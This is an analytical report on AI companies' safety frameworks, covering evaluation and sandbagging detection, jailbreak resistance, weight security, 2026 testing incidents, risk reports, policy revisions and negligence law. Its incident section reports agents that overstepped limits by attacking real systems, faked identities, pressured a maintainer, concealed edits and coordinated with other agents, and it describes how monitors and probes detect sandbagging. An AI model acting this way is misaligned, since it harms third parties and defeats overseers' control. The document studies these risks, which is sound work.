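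It is difficult to hide from an AI model that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and tried to hide from it where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model that knows it is in a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, including open-weight models several generations old. It tried two ways of catching them:

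- Monitors read the model's answers and written reasoning. On small models, they became less accurate as the tasks got harder.
- Probes look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, they worked well at every level of difficulty.

Both methods of detecting sandbagging became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, perhaps because honest mistakes on hard tasks look much like deliberate ones. By December 2025, AISI had not detected sandbagging in any model that had not been told to do it. This is somewhat reassuring, but only as far as the methods can be trusted.

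Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Outside guidance does not yet cover the hardest cases. The July guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of public AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and assessment by subject experts. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which provide most of the evidence in a decision about cyberattack, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

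### Deployment mitigations

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks got models to answer a wide range of harmful requests, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Attacks that get past safeguards had become much harder to find on some systems. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, by how long its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. Seven hours is also still less than a day's work for an expert.

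The difference seems to come from the safeguards rather than from the models getting smarter. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. This is encouraging, because it means developers can strengthen their safeguards by putting more effort into them. It also means outsiders can infer very little about the strength of a developer's deployment mitigations from a promise to have them, which all twelve frameworks contain. Some recent systems in AISI's tests were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

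Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injections, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate fell slightly, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with a hundred tries would succeed about 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and a model may resist some attacks consistently. Even so, blocking 93% of attempts would do little to stop someone who is free to keep trying. Safeguards that detect repeated attempts and ban the user could therefore help more than a small improvement in the refusal rate.

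Expert hours may also be a poor measure of safety from now on, because attackers with automated tools would not need to put in the hours themselves. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers usually respond by combining several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through all of them. The universal jailbreaks suggest that the layers do not fail independently, since AISI's experts got past whole systems, including some with extra monitoring. The layers do seem to have slowed the experts down. Bengio and colleagues consider layering much stronger than any single safeguard, but describe every current technique as flawed.

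These methods mostly fail once the public can download a model's weights. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and users can switch off any separate monitoring. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but according to Bengio and colleagues, further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising. In October 2026 AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, though not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

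Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed ones can help. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even perfect safeguards on closed models would therefore delay the spread of an ability by only months. That delay could still be valuable if software companies and governments used it to fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tools.

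### Weight security

Every other safeguard on a closed model depends on weight security, because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy as easily as users remove them from open-weight models.

Developers have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so outsiders must judge them mostly by how well the basic measures have worked in ordinary cybersecurity. There is no comparable public record of whether the stricter measures in the frameworks would stop attacks by the most capable states.

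AISI's security incident of July 2026 tested a control that would matter in a theft of model weights, although no weights were stolen. Stealing weights over a network requires sending out a very large file, and monitoring outgoing traffic is a standard way to notice. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff received an alert on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began investigating within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour. However, the unwanted activity had started on 25 July, and the alert came from general monitoring that was not designed to watch the tests. The quick response is encouraging, but the incident gives less reassurance that an alert will come early.

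Developers could produce better evidence of their security without revealing their defences. An outside team could try to steal a decoy file that the developer protects exactly as it protects its model weights. The developer could then publish how far the team got and how long the developer took to notice. A failed attempt would not prove that a state's attempt would also fail, but repeated attempts would show whether security was improving.

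### Governance review

Research on governance review has dealt mainly with how to organise it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, for example, is a proposal and does not measure what audits achieve. Judging the practice by its results would take records of how often reviewers delayed a release or required stronger safeguards, what errors they caught, and what they missed. Even with those records, twelve companies would be too few for the kind of statistical comparison King and Lenox made among chemical firms.

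Testing by outsiders has produced a more visible result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. These flaws were still there when developers handed over the models, so outside review clearly finds flaws that developers have not fixed. The count does not measure how many flaws remained or how much risk the repairs removed. AISI also has no legal power to demand access and depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

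Review can miss a problem when the approved procedure is out of date. AISI had judged that giving test agents open internet access was an acceptable risk for earlier models. It later concluded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A reviewer who checked only whether staff followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong.

### The testing incidents of 2026

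In the summer of 2026, models under test acted on real outside systems at several organisations. These incidents are the closest the industry has come to a field test of how it handles dangerous models. AISI has given one of the most detailed accounts.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a series of attacks. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

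Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it left behind.

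The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people being careful.

Some of the causes lay in the test itself. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. But the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

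Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, unlike in AISI's cases.

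Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. On the day of AISI's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that two more models had escaped their tests, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

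Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation to find out whether the models knew that their targets were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model's reasoning suggests that it believed nothing was real.

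According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may more often realise that they are being evaluated, in which case the improvement might disappear in real use. The improvement is also not universal, since AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

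### Whether the frameworks had addressed the risk

None of METR's nine common elements requires a developer to contain a model while testing it. Evaluation frequency concerns when to test, and securing model weights protects against theft. Deployment mitigations protect against harmful users, and testers often switch them off. Full capability elicitation adds to the danger because it calls for testing a model with fewer restrictions and better tools. AISI describes the settings it used as common practice in frontier evaluations. Testers who follow the elicitation advice more fully therefore have to isolate the model more carefully.

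Some individual frameworks came closer to a rule on containment. Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver covered loss of control or misalignment, and OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development. But these rules generally apply once a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer has to test the model to find out whether it has. A containment rule would have to apply before the first dangerous test.

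Developers use their best models internally before the public sees them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They warn that rules written for public release may not address the risks of this period. Laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice do require plans for managing risks from internal use. Toh (2026) also argues, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

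The incidents show that a dozen companies could agree on nine elements and still leave out a risk that soon materialised at several of them. In this case, alert strangers and ordinary network security provided the protection. The incidents do not show that the frameworks caused them, or that the frameworks' other parts are useless. AISI is not a developer, and no company's framework governed its tests.

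### Changes since the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on new controls. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing:

- Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and finer network controls restrict what the agent can reach.
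- Monitoring follows an evaluation while it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Evaluation designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

In the third and most fundamental change, AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Training a model to behave well then becomes an extra protection instead of the main one.

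Anthropic went further in restricting internet access. In October it reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension removes one route to outside harm but makes the tests less like the conditions in which a real attacker would use the model.

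*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) says that developers generally moved quickly to lock down their tests, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. The AISI incident supports this concern, since the agent had been active for three days before the alert. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

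The AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a broader conclusion in its statement of 12 October, warning that AI progress had outpaced several risk practices and that risks now arise during development. The statement followed the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. It set out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent, based on its three years of testing, though AISI does not want to impose them on developers. Controls at this earlier stage can include restricted networks, live monitoring, and limits that hold even if the model ignores its instructions, as the changes to AISI's own evaluations illustrate.

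Four days later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The practices start with technical controls and trained staff, then move to monitoring, preserving evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. An organisation should then verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. Most of this builds on established cybersecurity, so parts of it have a track record in other settings, but nobody has yet shown how well it works on agents that look for ways around their limits.

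The agencies also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Without the word "implicit", the behaviour of AISI's agents might not have counted, because AISI never told them to leave real people alone. The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. If enough developers did so using the same definition, outsiders could count incidents per thousand test runs and see whether the rate fell after a company changed its controls. Nuclear operators learn from small faults similarly, but they have inspectors who look for the faults, whereas these reports would depend on each company noticing its own incidents and choosing to disclose them.

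## Whether developers follow and keep what they publish

A company can ignore a good framework, follow a weak one fully, or keep its promises for two years and then replace them. Anyone who relies on a framework therefore needs to know how good the text is, whether the company follows it, and how long the company is likely to keep it. Outsiders know most about the quality of the texts, because anyone can read them.

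### How graders rate the texts

The most detailed rating is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the AI risk management group SaferAI. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. A company scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm promises earn more than statements that a company "may consider" something. The study gives a quotation and reasons for each of its 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

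Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The table shows the median in each area and the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined | A common weakness |
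|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | No company commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | For loss of control, most companies describe research they have yet to do |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | Seven companies score zero on internal audit |

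Most developers could improve their governance a great deal by copying their rivals, but copying would improve their risk analysis much less, because even the best practices combined score only 39%. No developer has a good way to state how much risk is acceptable and show that its thresholds keep risk within that limit.

SaferAI took the criteria for these scores from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and describes the criteria as an aspirational benchmark. A score of 18% therefore shows how far a framework falls short of practices that those industries developed over decades, but not that the company's models are dangerous. SaferAI also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch anything.

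SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. The ranking may be fair, but a framework shaped by SaferAI's ideas of good practice is likely to do well on SaferAI's criteria.

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- on safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute averaged grades from seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and David Krueger, who initiated a public statement on the dangers of AI. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence was collected up to 3 June and included survey answers from five of the nine companies in the index.

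The institute found that these five companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these "have weak teeth". Some lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute recommended removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

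The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and a panel less worried about those risks might have graded more generously. The grades also reflect more than the published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but each received a D-, largely because the panel took Chinese regulation into account.

The two ratings put the five companies in nearly the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind switching places. This is some reassurance that the grades are not arbitrary. But the institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four areas, so the graders probably started from a similar idea of what a framework should contain. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had developed their standards separately.

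### What is known about conduct

A high score for a framework does not show that the company follows it. The best-known broad study of conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier set of promises, which companies made from July 2023. It scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was lowest for weight security, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

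The eleven companies had probably done something to protect their most valuable files but published little about it, and the researchers could give credit only for what was public. A zero therefore means that outsiders cannot confirm that the company kept its promise, though it may have.

Clear breaches of the frameworks themselves are harder to find, partly because so many of the commitments are vague. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

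Anthropic has published some of its own lapses. When it revised its policy in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year and found four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring a policy change first.
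- Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the promised safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. They do look minor, except perhaps the weak elicitation, which can make a model seem safer than it is. Anthropic began tracking the gaps in elicitation, but in the other three cases it changed or clarified the policy. It had missed a three-month deadline by three days, and it extended that deadline to six months. It explained that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible. Still, Anthropic could change a rule after breaking it, which a company bound by someone else's rules generally cannot do.

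Anthropic's yearly outside review is a limited check on whether the company follows its published policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good.

### Reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 make closer checking possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the disclosure of an eleven-month gap in the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and because of it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

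Robust classifiers are among the few safeguards that Anthropic promises regardless of what its rivals do. The promise was clear and the company had strong reasons to keep it, yet the safeguard had a gap for most of a year, which no rating of the text could have revealed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of the report's contents alarming but had expected mistakes at least as bad. He had not expected the company to disclose them all.

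The report's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research proved more controversial. The speed-up matters because doubling the rate of AI progress is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but still short of a doubling. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

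In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the speed-up as roughly two rather than below two.

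Anthropic's public sentence was literally defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the speed-up that precisely. METR assessed the company separately in October, and its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Given that much uncertainty, Anthropic told readers less than it knew when it stated flatly that the figure was below the threshold.

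METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that the conclusion of the previous report, from February, lacked adequate support because it relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR wrote two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

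For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which left readers less able to check METR's judgments. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from when they reviewed another part of the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it redacted nothing.

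Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Helping them do so is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which METR said it regretted.

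Some readers thought the public evidence already showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued this on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

The announcement may not have triggered the policy's main safeguard against self-assessment, which is outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic must obtain a review if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic did not base its announcement on any current model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did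 not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On a literal reading, the company had met its threshold while none of its released models had, so the review requirement might not yet apply. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but according to thezvi it had not done so by the time of the August report.

Anthropic has also kept some of its promises early. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, included an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounty results. The company graded its own work, but it had set a date and a standard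 in advance, and few commitments in the frameworks have both.

### Nine versions of one policy

A company can comply fully with a safety framework it has just weakened. Anthropic's policy is the best one for studying this because it is the oldest and the company publishes a log of its changes. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how each change affected Anthropic's obligations.

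| Version | In effect | Main changes | Effect on obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Testing interval extended to six months, broader exception for rivals' behaviour | Looser on these points |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, research threshold split in two | Stricter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the attackers that security must stop | Looser |
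| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled progress, statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons | Disputable |
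| 3.4 | July 2026 | Acceleration threshold excludes AI that only keeps progress from slowing | Slightly looser |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The most important revision was Version 3.0, a rewrite that removed this language.

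It also reversed the starting point for future safeguards, as GovAI explains. Previously, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker requirements and adopts stricter ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. The old rules would also have required an "affirmative case", an argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and instead recommended that the whole industry make a similar argument.

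In return, Anthropic promised the roadmap and Risk Reports every three to six months. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost. A stricter competitor could therefore lead Anthropic to raise its standards, whereas the marginal-risk clauses work in the opposite direction.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' objections

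Anthropic gave its reasons in a review of what the policy had achieved. The company thought the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, such as classifiers for biological weapons, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, but that its other hopes for the policy had not been met.

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when models became dangerous, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not establish that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND considers its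 fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. GovAI reports that Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive response.

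Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while its competitors continued could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It concedes in its current policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise to pause in anticipation of a conflict between safety and competition, not because it had tried to pause and seen the harm.

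Critics objected to both the new text and the way Anthropic had presented the old one. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would instead release models based on arguments it found reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that employees had described the policy to them in exactly those terms more than a dozen times.

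GovAI disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. It later became more positive. GovAI had never thought a pause likely, and the earlier versions already contained an exception that would have let Anthropic avoid one. It concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

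That argument is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken its pledge. Events in November 2026 make this less certain. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

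The company thus managed to pause for six weeks, though it had supposedly found it unrealistic to promise a pause. Supporters of the rewrite can reply that this is much easier than stopping until adequate safeguards are in place. But the company also decides when a voluntary pause ends, and the old pledge at least gave outsiders a standard for judging that decision.

### Revisions at other companies

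OpenAI replaced the test version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, reducing four risk levels to two thresholds, ending its tracking of persuasion as a risk, and adding its marginal-risk clause. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework that September and added harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with persuasion. The Future of Life Institute also credits the third version with covering misalignment and internal deployment.

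OpenAI stopped tracking a risk five months before another company started tracking a very similar one. If both were learning from experience, they drew opposite conclusions. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI wrote it with legal requirements in mind, so regulation explains why the risk was added back at least as well as new evidence would.

xAI is the least flattering case. SaferAI notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, though the draft was not binding and xAI may have had other reasons for the change.

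### Learning from use or a practice not yet settled

Frequent revision could mean that a company is learning, and Anthropic's log fits this reading. Some changes tighten its commitments and others loosen them, and many respond to a specific problem, such as ambiguous wording. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards when it weakened its promises about future ones. A company that had not changed its 2023 text after three years of rapid progress would hardly deserve more confidence than one that revised it.

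The timing of the changes that loosened commitments supports a less generous reading. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for entry-level research, but that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming harder. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its framework.

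A company might change a rule when a model comes close to it either to escape the rule or because it has learned something, since nobody can be sure whether a rule works until then. Outsiders cannot tell which from the dates alone. It would help if a company that changed a threshold also published what the old wording would have required of its current models, so that outsiders could see whether the revision had removed any obligations.

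Another test is whether a company changes thresholds it admits to having crossed. In August, thezvi expected Anthropic to modify such thresholds. In November, Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met under the wording it had adopted in July, which counts against that prediction. But meeting this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, so the company had less reason to avoid declaring it met.

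Even on the generous reading, the practice is not settled, because a company that is still working out what its thresholds mean may well change them again. Such changes also affect how to interpret the similarity among frameworks, since many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. METR's December 2025 count compared them with a version that Anthropic replaced two months later, so some of those companies may now be keeping a commitment that Anthropic has withdrawn.

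## Whether courts would treat common practice as reasonable care

If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer for failing to prevent it, the developer would probably argue that its safeguards were as good as other developers'. In a US court, that argument would help but not decide the case, because common practice is only evidence of what reasonable care requires.

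No court is known to have ruled on a safety framework. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. Hurwitz and Lu's survey in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), discusses no ruling on a framework. The best guide is therefore how courts have treated common practice in other industries.

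### Negligence and custom

A person or company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so injures someone. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was real. Each point has to be more likely than not. Risky conduct that hurts nobody is not enough to make someone liable for negligence.

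A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached its duty of care, and does so by asking what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's position. An AI developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a commonly used technique. But the jury would not expect it to have adopted cutting-edge research that few others had put into practice.

The common practice of a trade, which lawyers call custom, shows a jury which precautions are practical and which ones people in the trade consider worth the cost. US courts admit custom as evidence for either side, but they can still find that a whole industry was careless. The case usually cited for this is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which involved tugboats.

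### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the T. J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Hand (1932) recounts in *The T. J. Hooper* that they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. By noon the next day they were in a gale. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank off New Jersey with its cargo, after rescuers had taken off the crew. The owners of the coal sued the barges, and the owner of the barges sued the tugs.

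Other tugs on the same route had escaped the storm. A radio forecast on 8 March predicted rising easterly winds. One master who received it and saw his barometer falling put in at the breakwater that afternoon, and three more tows followed him. An evening forecast gave a stronger warning. The Hooper and the Montrose received neither forecast, because the only radios on board were the crew's own and did not work.

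The trial judge thought the tugs' owner had departed from custom. According to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a case summary for law students, one of the owner's own witnesses testified that 90% of tugs on that coast had radios, and the judge found the practice almost universal. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion on appeal, also held the tugs liable but thought there was no such custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left radios to their crews.

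Both judges could have been right about the facts, since nine in ten tugs might have carried radios even if nearly all the owners had left the crews to buy them. Whether a custom exists can depend on how one describes it. The same problem would arise with safety frameworks, since either nine or all twelve have capability thresholds, depending on how one defines the term.

Hand could decide the case without finding a custom. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but not always, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In his view, courts must decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a defendant cannot excuse their absence by showing that nobody takes them. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and a great protection. Because some owners thought radios necessary, Hand was content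 to conclude that they were right and that the owners who did without were "too slack". With working sets, the tugs would have received the warnings.

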